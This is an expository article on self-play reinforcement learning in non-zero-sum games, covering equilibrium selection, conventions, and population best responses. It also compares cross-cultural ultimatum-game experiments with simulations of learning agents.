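# Self-play training in non-zero-sum games and what human players accept

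## What self-play guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play a game against current or earlier copies of itself. It needs no human opponent and often no record of human games, and it has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any person. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

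Many interactions between people are non-zero-sum, or general-sum, games, in which players can gain or lose together and so have something to agree on. A buyer and a seller both gain if they agree on a price and both lose if they walk away. Two cooks in one kitchen, or two countries in an alliance, are in a similar position. Researchers have also used self-play in these games, with mixed results. Some of the agents were good partners for people, while others made offers that people refused, relied on signals that people could not read, or got into conflicts that left everyone with less. The results vary because the guarantee that self-play has in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to other games.

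### Rewards, best responses and equilibria

Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever brought more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can involve chance, such as playing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. When the surroundings stay the same, as in a maze, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward.

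In a game with more than one player, the policy that earns a player the most depends on what the others do. Game theorists call that policy a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that policies may choose actions at random.

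Garrido-Merchán (2026) connects equilibrium to training in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. If every player but one keeps a fixed policy, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which has a best policy. An equilibrium is a point where all the agents have stopped improving. A self-play run has therefore found an equilibrium if it settles and no copy can improve further, but how much that equilibrium is worth depends on the game.

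### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

R(a, b) is the amount the first player wins from the second when they use policies a and b. The first player can look for the policy with the best worst case, and the second for the policy that minimizes the most the first player can win. Von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that both policies give the same amount, called the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

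For such a game *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an equilibrium (a, b) by a pair of inequalities, which hold for every alternative a′ and b′:

R(a′, b) ≤ R(a, b) ≤ R(a, b′)

The right-hand half guarantees that if the first player keeps to a, its average winnings will not fall below R(a, b), whoever the opponent is and however they play.

A game can have several equilibria, and two training runs could find different ones. In a two-player zero-sum game this does no harm. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, and let R be the first player's payoff. Then R(a, b) ≥ R(c, b), because switching from a to c cannot help the first player, and R(c, b) ≥ R(c, d), because switching from d to b cannot help the second. Likewise, R(c, d) ≥ R(a, d) and R(a, d) ≥ R(a, b). The chain starts and ends with R(a, b), so all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and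 the payoff stays the same even if the two players take their policies from different equilibria.

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, checked this by steering self-play toward different equilibria in five small games whose equilibria are all known. The choice of equilibrium changed the result by about one ten-thousandth against an opponent playing its best response. It mattered only against fixed opponents that were not playing an equilibrium.

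This is why a chess program can train well enough against a copy of itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) state in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play can solve any finite game of this class, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Researchers still build on this result. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one language model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, so that at equilibrium the defender answers every possible attack safely.

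Even here, the guarantee applies only to equilibria, and a simple learning rule may circle around an equilibrium without ever reaching it. Garrido-Merchán works through matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the other's past moves. After twenty thousand rounds, each has shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, very close to the equilibrium frequency of 50 per cent. But in any given round, each player's policy is a fixed choice of heads or tails, and an opponent who knew it would win every time. Sound methods therefore keep the average of the policies or add a penalty that damps the circling.

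A policy that is guaranteed not to lose also won't necessarily win as much as possible. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every round. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that the equilibrium programs beat everybody, but that a human expert might take more money from a weak player.

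The guarantee also requires that there be only two players. With three or more, a fixed total payoff does not guarantee that equilibria are equal in value or interchangeable. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) models the alignment of language models as a game. Self-play provably finds an equilibrium in the two-player version, but no general guarantee exists for more players. Self-play can still do well in practice, as it did in six-player poker, but the evidence is then experimental.

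### A game of dividing ten

A game small enough to work out by hand shows what goes wrong outside zero-sum games. Two players each claim a whole number from a pot of 10, without talking to each other. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each player receives its claim; otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose the first player claims 6 and the second claims 4. If either asks for more, the claims clash and it gets nothing; if either asks for less, it gets less. So (6, 4) is an equilibrium. The same check works for (5, 5) and (4, 6), and for any other pair that adds up to 10. Here is what an agent and a person earn from the middling claims, the agent's earnings first:

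| Agent's claim | Person claims 4 | Person claims 5 | Person claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An agent can learn this game by playing against a copy of itself, with one copy in seat A, the other in seat B, and a policy that can depend on the seat. One training run may settle on 6 for seat A and 4 for seat B, another on the reverse, and another on 5 for both. All three runs produce the same training score, because the copies always split the whole 10 and the agent averages 5 over the two seats.

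Suppose the agent that learned to claim 6 in seat A and 4 in seat B plays a person who always claims 5. In seat A, the agent claims 6 and both get nothing. In seat B, it claims 4, the person gets 5, and 1 goes unclaimed. The agent's average drops from 5 to 2, although its policy is optimal against a copy of itself. In chess, an agent could play its part of one equilibrium against someone playing another and lose nothing, but here the two players' claims may not add up to the total.

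Some equilibria are poor even when both players play the same one. If each player claims 4 two thirds of the time and 6 one third of the time, a claim of 4 always succeeds and earns 4. A claim of 6 succeeds two times in three, so it also earns 4 on average. Any other claim earns less, so neither player gains by changing strategy, yet each averages 4 when 5 was available. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in a textbook game about a couple who want to go out together but disagree about opera and football. Two of its equilibria give 2 to one partner and 1 to the other, and another gives each of them two thirds. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

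An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nothing could improve it for one party without making another worse off. Every division that uses all 10 units qualifies, including (9, 1). The pair of claims (4, 5) does not, because either party could have had the remaining unit. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste but not unequal divisions.

The Nash bargaining solution picks a single division: the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If both go home with nothing when talks fail, and the first party gets x, the calculation is

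gain × gain = x(10 − x) = 10x − x²

which is largest where 10 − 2x = 0, so x = 5.

If the first party has a fallback worth 2, the product becomes (x − 2)(10 − x), which peaks at x = 6, so a party with a better fallback gets a larger share. The solution follows from a few axioms, including that the outcome is Pareto-optimal and that parties in identical positions get the same payoff.

The Nash solution is only one of several standards for dividing a gain. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a risk-averse party whose satisfaction grows only with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives that party a third of the total, whereas a rival rule that equalises the parties' relative gains gives it about 38 per cent. Neither calculation shows that people would accept the result.

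### Why the agent and the person part ways

When an agent claims 6 and a person claims 5, both get zero. This result has more than one possible explanation, and the remedy depends on which one is correct.

The agent may have learned a different convention. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others follow it too, like driving on the left. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that complex games may have arbitrarily many conventions, of which people use a small subset. Its clearest example is language. Agents that learn to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, so an English speaker could not communicate with them. More computing power does not help, since the agents' private language may already serve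 them perfectly well. This seems to be why self-play agents have failed with human players in the negotiation board game Diplomacy.

Or people may want something that the reward leaves out, such as fairness. The agent's reward counts units of the pot, but a person may care enough about fairness to turn down money over a lopsided split. If someone would rather have nothing than accept 4 against 6, the pair (6, 4) is not an equilibrium, because that person gains by departing from it. In that case, self-play solves a game whose payoffs differ from the person's.

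A small experiment would separate these two explanations by telling the person beforehand that the agent will claim 6. Somebody who was merely following another convention would then claim 4 and take the money, while somebody who objects to the split would claim 5 again, knowing that this forfeits the money.

Self-play can also fail when no human is involved, because self-interested learners can settle on an outcome that is bad for both. In the game of dividing ten, both players claiming the entire 10 is an equilibrium. Against a claim of 10, every claim earns nothing, so neither player can earn more by changing only their own claim.

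The famous case is the prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. It gives the players a total of 2, while mutual cooperation would give them 6.

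Learners can also drift to the worse of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 1. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens when players take turns revising their choices, usually for the better but occasionally by mistake. As mistakes become rare, the pair ends up spending 99.995 per cent of its time on hare. Longer training of the same kind would not change this, because the learning rule favours hare, which is safer if a partner makes a mistake.

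An agent stuck in this way scores badly with copies of itself, so its developers can see the problem in the training results. If the agent has learned a convention that people don't use, or lacks an aim that human players have, the problem doesn't show until it plays with someone new.

### Playing an equilibrium or answering a population

If reaching an equilibrium guarantees so little, training needs another target. Garrido-Merchán lists several defensible ones for general-sum games. One is the highest total payoff, when the designer controls everyone's rewards. Another is a best response to a specified population of opponents, which requires the agent to do well with the people it will actually meet rather than be safe against every possible opponent.

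Brown came to this view through Diplomacy. In the Latent Space interview, he recalls that he first approached the game like poker, planning to compute an equilibrium and play it, but found that this does not work where players need to collaborate. He compares it to joining a table where everybody speaks French, where it makes sense to speak French too. According to *Lecture 06 (2025)*, notes on a talk he gave at Berkeley that October, he suggested that developers may really want a "population best response".

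In the game of dividing ten, suppose that 20 per cent of people claim 4, 70 per cent claim 5 and 10 per cent claim 6. An agent trained to an equilibrium in which it claims 6 and the other player claims 4 would average 1.2. An agent that claims 4 always gets 4, and one that claims 5 succeeds nine times in ten and averages 4.5, so 5 is the best response. If enough people switched from claiming 5 to claiming 6 that more than a fifth claimed 6, the best response would be 4. Self-play alone cannot determine the best claim, because that depends on what people in the population claim.

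*UC Berkeley Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, erinjerri's account of the same lecture, reports Brown's view that performing well with humans may require human data. The usual way to use such data is behavioural cloning, which trains an imitation policy to predict what human players do. The developer adjusts a neural network to give the highest possible probability to the moves that people made in recorded games.

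An imitation policy models how a population plays, but it is not necessarily the best response to that population. In the example above, an agent that imitated people exactly would claim 6 a tenth of the time and average about 4.07, while the best response averages 4.5. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise argue that in cooperative settings the best policy is closer to a best response to human behaviour than to a copy of it. They also note that imitation policies tend to play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

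The population target has drawbacks of its own. An agent that departs from a safe policy to suit particular opponents lets them exploit it. Brown's example is a rock-paper-scissors player who throws paper five times in a row to tempt the opponent into scissors, then throws rock. Learning how particular opponents play also takes data. By Brown's account, a good poker player can size up an opponent within a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed something like 10,000. And the reduction to a single-agent problem holds only while the population doesn't change. People who meet the same agent every day will adjust to it, so the best response to last year's players may work badly with this year's.

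A best response still serves the agent's own interest. If nearly everyone in a population would accept 3 out of 10, the best response is to claim 7. The agent has then learned what people tolerate, which may be quite different from what they think is fair, and its reward gives it no reason to offer more.

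## What people accept in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the suggested share; otherwise, both get nothing. In most experiments, the players are anonymous and meet only once.

In the ultimatum game, the responder sees the proposal before deciding, unlike the players in the game of dividing ten. A refusal therefore cannot happen because the two players follow different conventions, which makes the ultimatum game a good test of whether people want something besides money.

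### What self-interested players would do

In the ultimatum game, the proposer divides a pie of size p into x for the proposer and y for the responder, where x + y = p. The responder then accepts (δ = 1) or rejects (δ = 0) the division, and the players receive δx and δy (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*).

Suppose that the pie is 10 coins, that both players care only about their own money, and that both know this. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision:

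1. The responder gets y by accepting and 0 by rejecting. Any offer of at least 1 coin is therefore worth accepting. An offer of 0 makes no difference either way.
2. The proposer can work this out, and so expects to keep 10 − y after any offer of at least 1.
3. That amount is largest when y is smallest, so the proposer offers 1 coin and keeps 9. If the responder would also accept 0, the proposer can keep all 10.

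The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response at every point the game could reach, including after offers that the proposer never makes.

Without subgame perfection, any division of the pie can be a Nash equilibrium, as in the game of dividing ten. For example, if the responder's policy is to refuse anything below 5, the proposer's best response is to offer 5. The responder then never sees a lower offer and so loses nothing by keeping the policy. Subgame perfection excludes such equilibria because a self-interested responder would accept an offer of 1, so the threat to refuse it is not credible.

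Generous offers are weak evidence against self-interest, since a selfish proposer may make them for fear of a refusal. Güth and Kocher regard the refusals as the more serious problem for the theory that players are self-interested. A responder who rejects a positive offer gives up money and has no later move in which to recover it.

### Offers and refusals in the laboratory

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, in which pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that proposers offered 36.7 per cent of the sum on average, and that one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

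Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 per cent of the money being divided, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. The median amount at stake was only 10 dollars, and 64 per cent of the results came from groups of mainly economics or business students. Proposers with experience of the game offered somewhat less than beginners.

Proposers make their typical offer partly out of generosity and partly to avoid refusal. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the offer. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which dictators still gave away 28.3 per cent on average, though 36 per cent of them gave nothing. The gap between that average and the typical ultimatum game offer of 40 per cent suggests how much responders gain from having a veto.

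An overall rejection rate of 16 per cent is a poor guide to how responders treat low offers, because proposers seldom make them. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a 2001 study led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, estimated that responders in industrial societies reject offers below 20 per cent of the pie with a probability of 40 to 60 per cent. To learn more from each person, many experimenters use the strategy method, in which responders state in advance which offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less willing to accept under this method.

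*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) used the strategy method in 15 populations. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports the results for a group of Kenyan farmers and a group of American students. The table below shows the share of responders who would accept each offer and the proposer's average earnings from a pie of 100, calculated as the chance of acceptance times the amount the proposer keeps.

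| Offer | Farmers who accept | Proposer's average with farmers | Students who accept | Proposer's average with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
| 30 | 52% | 36 | 85% | 60 |
| 40 | 96% | 58 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer 40 to the farmers and 30 to the students. These were also the most common offers in each group, so the proposers may have been as selfish as the theory assumes, provided they knew their responders. (CORE Econ puts the farmers' acceptance of 40 at 89 per cent in one passage and 96 in another, but 40 is the best offer either way.)

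If a proposer made the Kenyan farmers the offer that earns the most from the students, nearly half of the farmers would refuse, and the proposer would average 36 instead of 58. The opposite mistake, offering the students 40, would lower the proposer's average by only about 6. A proposer who does not know the responders therefore risks less by offering too much than by offering too little.

Adults in rural Missouri also played the game. Almost every proposer there offered half, and responders were even more likely than the farmers to reject low offers, so the table should not be read as a comparison of Kenyans with Americans.

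### Differences between societies

The 2001 study ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is usually close to 44 per cent.

Refusals varied even more. Machiguenga responders rejected one of 21 offers, although over three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent of the stake. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of 70. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24 per cent of all offers and 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers of more than half about as often as unfairly low ones.

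Average offers were higher in societies where people gain more from working together and rely more on markets. Together, these two features accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Sex, age and relative wealth made no significant difference. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift obliges the receiver to repay it when the giver chooses, so people often refuse large gifts. Hadza hunters share meat reluctantly and under social pressure, which fits their low offers and frequent refusals.

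These samples were small, often 20 or 30 pairs, and the procedures varied somewhat from place to place. The 2006 study, which covered 1,762 adults across three games, was more uniform. It fixed the stake at one day's local wage and let people play only after they had answered test questions correctly. In every population, people rejected offers more often as the offers fell from half the stake to nothing. Overall, 56.5 per cent of responders would reject an offer of 10 per cent, but the figure was under 15 per cent in five populations and over 60 per cent in four.

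Henrich and colleagues also calculated that the offer that would earn a proposer the most was 10 per cent of the stake in eight of the populations and 50 per cent in two. The subgame-perfect prediction is therefore close to a selfish proposer's best offer in some societies, but following it in others would cost the proposer money. Results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane largely matched those of the first round, which makes it less likely that the differences between societies are due to sampling error.

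### Higher stakes

Most of these experiments involved a few dollars or a day's pay, and people may find it easy to reject an insulting offer when so little is at stake. Steffen Andersen and four colleagues tested this in villages in northeast India, in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). According to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), 916 participants played for sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 410 dollars, or 1,600 hours of local wages. Proposers seldom make low offers, so the experimenters worded the instructions to encourage low ones.

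As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share of the money, though a larger sum, and responders became less likely to reject a given share. At the highest stake, responders rejected one offer in 24 trials, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an outline of the paper on an economics blog. At the second-highest stake, worth about a month's income, they rejected more than a quarter of the offers.

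People will thus give up a share of a month's income to reject an unfair split, but hardly anyone gave up a share of a year's income. With only one rejection in 24, the true rejection rate at the higher stakes could still be as high as about a fifth, and the instructions may have affected responders as well as proposers.

Other research also finds fewer rejections when stakes are higher, but the effect on offers is less clear. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were lower with larger pies, and that the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points from the smallest pies to the largest. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 experiments on the ultimatum and dictator games and found almost no effect of stakes on ultimatum offers. This may be because a proposer with more to gain from a low offer also has more to lose if the responder refuses.

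### Why people refuse money

Economists have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about when people will refuse.

One is inequity aversion, a preference for smaller differences between one's own payoff and other people's. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave it its best-known form in 1999. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the player's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

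The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and is less than 1.

Consider a responder with α = 1 and a pie of 10. An offer of 3 leaves the responder 4 behind, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of 4 leaves a gap of 2 and is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the responder accepts. In general, a responder accepts a share s below one half if

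s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is one third of the pie when α = 1, and it approaches one half as α grows but never passes it. By the same formula, anyone who accepts 30 per cent must have an α of 0.75 or less, so the acceptance rates imply that this is true of 52 per cent of the Kenyan farmers and 85 per cent of the students.

Proposers can be inequity-averse too. A proposer with β above one half would split the coins evenly even if the responder couldn't refuse, because each coin given away costs the proposer 1 but narrows the gap by 2. A proposer with a lower β offers only as much as the risk of refusal justifies.

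The model fits the basic pattern of refusals but has trouble with two results. Its threshold is a share of the pie, so a tenfold increase in the stakes should not affect refusals, but refusals fell in India when the stakes rose. With β below 1, nobody should reject an offer of more than half, but some people did in six of the 14 non-student populations reported in 2006. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked raised a more general objection in 2010. Pure selfishness is the special case in which α and β are both zero, so if researchers choose the parameters after seeing the data, the model can never fit worse than selfishness.

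A rival explanation is reciprocity, in which people respond to how kindly the other player has treated them. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, the kindness of an action depends on how its result for the other player compares with the middle of the range that player could have received. If a proposer expects any offer to succeed, the responder could get anything from nothing to the whole pie. The middle is one half, so an offer of 20 per cent has a kindness of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A player's utility is

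own money + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Accepting the offer counts as neutral, with a kindness of 0, while rejecting it takes everything from the proposer and has a kindness of −1. For a pie worth P, accepting yields 0.2P − 0.3 and rejecting yields 0. The responder therefore rejects 20 per cent of a pie worth less than 1.5 and accepts the same share of a larger one. (P is in units that set money against kindness, and Rabin designed the model for games in which both players choose at once, so this is a simplified use of it.)

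Rabin's approach accounts for the effect of stakes. It also implies that responses to an offer should depend on what else the proposer could have done. Under inequity aversion they should not, because only the final amounts count. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) by limiting proposers to two possible offers. When a proposer could have split 10 evenly but offered 2, about 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, about 9 per cent did. Responders clearly took intentions into account, but about 18 per cent rejected an offer of 2 even when the proposer had no other choice, which points to a dislike of the unequal outcome itself.

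People also punish on behalf of others, so personal resentment cannot be the whole motive either. In another game in the 2006 study, a third player watched a proposer divide money with someone who had no say. Two thirds of the third players were willing to spend a fifth of their money to fine a proposer who gave nothing. They were enforcing a fairness norm, a shared expectation about which divisions are acceptable.

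People may also be following habits from daily life, where those known for accepting poor terms get worse offers later. This would explain why play in the small-scale societies resembled local customs of sharing and gift-giving. Players could follow such habits even if they understood the rules, and Henrich and colleagues concluded from interviews in many of the 2001 societies that participants did not expect their choices to become public. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found in 1995 that hiding players' choices from the experimenter raised the proportion of outcomes matching the selfish prediction from 30 to 46 per cent. Removing the responder's power to punish the proposer raised it to nearly 100 per cent, a much larger effect than that of being watched. Habit and reputation may explain how people came to dislike unfair offers, in which case they are compatible with both inequity aversion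 and reciprocity.

The remaining possibility is that responders are selfish but make mistakes, especially when mistakes are cheap. Rejecting 1 out of 10 costs a responder only 1. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, tested this idea using a standard model of noisy choice, in which a selfish responder accepts a share s with probability

e^(λs) / (e^(λs) + 1)

where λ measures how sensitive the responder is to money. When the offer is zero, the responder has no reason to prefer either answer and accepts half the time. For any positive offer the probability is above one half, whatever the value of λ. In data pooled from 11 studies, however, responders rejected the lowest offers more often than they accepted them.

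Akdeniz and van Veelen also looked at eight studies that asked each responder for the smallest offer they would accept. More people set a minimum between 25 and 50 per cent of the pie than one below 25 per cent. If refusals were mistakes, zero would be the most common minimum and higher ones would be steadily rarer. This also counts against learning models that reproduce the average human offer but treat every refusal as an error. Mistakes surely occur, and they may account for some of the effect of stakes, but they cannot explain why people refuse at all.

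### What "accepted by people" can mean

The rules and the setting also change what people accept. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles to the players, even splits almost disappeared and offers fell to around a third of the pie. People seem more willing to share a windfall equally than an advantage they have earned. Competition between responders also lowers the offers they accept. In an experiment that CORE Econ describes, the average accepted offer was 43 per cent with one responder and 26 per cent when two competed for the same offer. A responder who has a competitor may not punish the proposer by refusing, because the other responder may accept.

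There is thus no single fair offer for a bargaining agent to learn. The probability that an offer is accepted depends on who the responder is, how much money is involved and how the parties came to be bargaining. For an offer of 30 per cent, 85 per cent of the American students and about half of the Kenyan farmers would accept, and either figure could change if the sum being divided were worth a year's wages.

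People can also accept far less than they offer. In the 2001 study, Tsimane responders rejected no offers, but proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and their most common offer was half. An agent trained to maximise its earnings from Tsimane responders would make the smallest possible offer, while one trained to imitate Tsimane proposers would usually offer a third or more.

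## What learning agents do in the ultimatum game

Self-play in the ultimatum game may not end in minimal offers, the subgame-perfect outcome that people often expect. Most learning agents adjust to what their own actions earn rather than reasoning backward from the responder's decision. A responder trained this way learns to accept low offers only if it receives some, and proposers may stop making them before it has learned to accept them.

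Suppose the pie is 10, proposers offer 3 and responders refuse anything less. This is one of the game's many Nash equilibria. Now suppose one proposer in a hundred offers 1 instead. A responder who refuses it gives up 1, an average of 0.01 per game, while the proposer gets nothing instead of 7. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to stop making low offers, and responders have only a very weak one to start accepting them. If low offers disappear first, responders never learn to accept them, because refusing offers that no one makes doesn't lower their payoff.

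### Why learning can stop short of minimal offers

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modeled this race mathematically in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. The pie is 40, offers run from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. Each of the 40 pairs in which the offer equals the minimum is a Nash equilibrium, but only the pair at 1 is subgame-perfect. The model has separate large populations of proposers and responders, so it is not strictly self-play, but an agent that learns both roles against copies of itself faces much the same pressures.

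Strategies spread in the model if they earn more than the average. For proposers who offer i, the rule is

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where xᵢ is the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ is what that offer earns against the current responders, and π̄ is the average for all proposers. Biologists use this rule, the replicator equation, to describe natural selection. Gale and colleagues show that it can also describe players who drop a strategy when its earnings disappoint them.

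When all strategies started equally common, proposers settled on an offer of 9, or 22.5 per cent of the pie. Low offers died out before the responders who refused them did.

This result might depend on low offers vanishing completely, so Gale and colleagues added noise. A small share of each population continually adopted strategies at random, as if mistaking the game for another. Low offers never disappeared, so responders were always under some pressure to accept them. The outcome depended on which population was noisier.

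| Noise among responders, compared with proposers | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least ten times higher | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| Ten times lower | 2 or 3 |
| At least a hundred times lower | 1 |

Noisy proposers keep making low offers, which teaches responders to accept them, while noise among responders keeps producing some who refuse. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because players take less care when less is at stake, and a responder facing a tiny offer has almost nothing to lose. When they made the noise depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried.

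In reinforcement learning, this noise corresponds to exploration, in which an agent acts at random to find out what happens. If the model applies to such agents, one that explores equally in both roles should end up offering more than the minimum, while one that explores mainly as a proposer should end up offering the minimum.

The final offer also depends on the starting policy. In runs where all responders began with the same minimum, the final offer generally equalled that minimum if it was below 10, and was usually 10 if the minimum was 10 or somewhat above. Offers therefore stay at 1 in a population that starts by accepting 1, but end up at about a quarter of the pie in one that starts with human-like demands. Equilibria with low offers are also easier to stabilise, according to *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game*, partly because proposers would lose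 more by leaving them.

A quarter of the pie is still well below the 40 per cent that people typically offer, and Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure. The model matches human behaviour less well on refusals. Once it settles, responders refuse almost no offers, although many would have refused an offer lower than the going one. People in experiments keep refusing offers in later rounds, which can happen in this model only while learning is unfinished. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where the weaker party can usually look for a better deal elsewhere.

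Akdeniz and van Veelen object that offers in the model stay high mainly because of the noise itself. A strategy drawn at random from the whole range asks for half the pie on average, so a steady supply of random strategies pushes offers and minimums upward. When they changed the model so that players made only small, random adjustments to their existing strategies, it took far more noise to reach the same average offer. Neither version reproduces the minimums that people set, because low minimums are the most common in both. The model shows that trial and error can lead to offers well above the smallest possible offer, but it is a poor explanation of why people refuse.

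### Learning from one game at a time

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used a simpler learning rule and compared it with human play. In their version of the game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 out of 10, and the responder decides in advance the largest demand it will accept. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for each option and chooses options with probability proportional to these numbers. After each game, the player adds its earnings to the propensity of the option it used.

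Suppose the nine propensities start out equal and add up to 10, so each option has a probability of 11 per cent. If a proposer demands 6 and gets it, the propensity for that demand rises from 1.11 to 7.11, and its probability rises to 7.11/16, or 44 per cent. Responders learn most slowly from the lowest offers. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, so the probability of the option it used rises to 2.11/11, or 19 per cent. After a refusal, nothing changes for either player.

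Roth and Erev ran this rule 100 times from random starting propensities, with 100,000 rounds in each run. In one version, options disappeared once their probability fell below 1 per cent. The minimal offer of 1 was the most common offer in five of these runs, and an offer from 2 to 5 was the most common in 77. Results were similar when players also credited a small part of each payoff to neighbouring options, which kept those options in use.

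Forgetting changed the outcome. Without it, the propensities keep growing, so each new payoff has less influence and learning nearly stops before the weak pressure on responders takes effect. Roth and Erev combined the credit for neighbouring options with a forgetting rule that shrank every propensity by 0.1 per cent per round. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer was 1 or 2 in 92 of the 100 runs. They continued five runs to a million rounds, and all five ended at 1.

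Roth and Erev compared their simulations with data from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, where people played ten rounds against different opponents. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was half the money. By the tenth round it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but had risen to 60 per cent in Israel and between 55 and 60 per cent in Japan. When Roth and Erev started their simulations from the first-round behaviour in each country, the simulated players' demands diverged between countries in much the same way.

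The learning rule has no general bias toward equal shares. Roth and Ever also applied it to a market in which several buyers bid for one seller's item. The rule moved quickly to the extreme equilibrium, in which the seller gets almost everything, and so did people. The ultimatum game itself slows learning, because a proposer whose offer is accepted never finds out whether a lower one would have been accepted too. Vriend, an economist who also studied reinforcement learning in this game, likewise blames an asymmetry in what players can deduce from their experience.

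Roth and Erev conclude that the intermediate stage of learning may predict human behaviour better than its end point. That makes sense for people who play ten rounds. But a computer can play a million rounds of such a simple game within minutes, so an agent may well reach the end point, which is a minimal offer when the learning model includes forgetting and some experimentation. The simulations also match people mainly in how offers change. Simulated responders refuse low offers because they have not yet learned to accept them, whereas many people refuse because they object to the split.

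### Memory and fixed partners

Zhong, Kimbrough and Wu (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, gave two agents a pie of 63 and no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent usually chose the action with the best average reward so far and occasionally chose another at random. The proposer ended up always offering less than 10, and the responder nearly always accepted.

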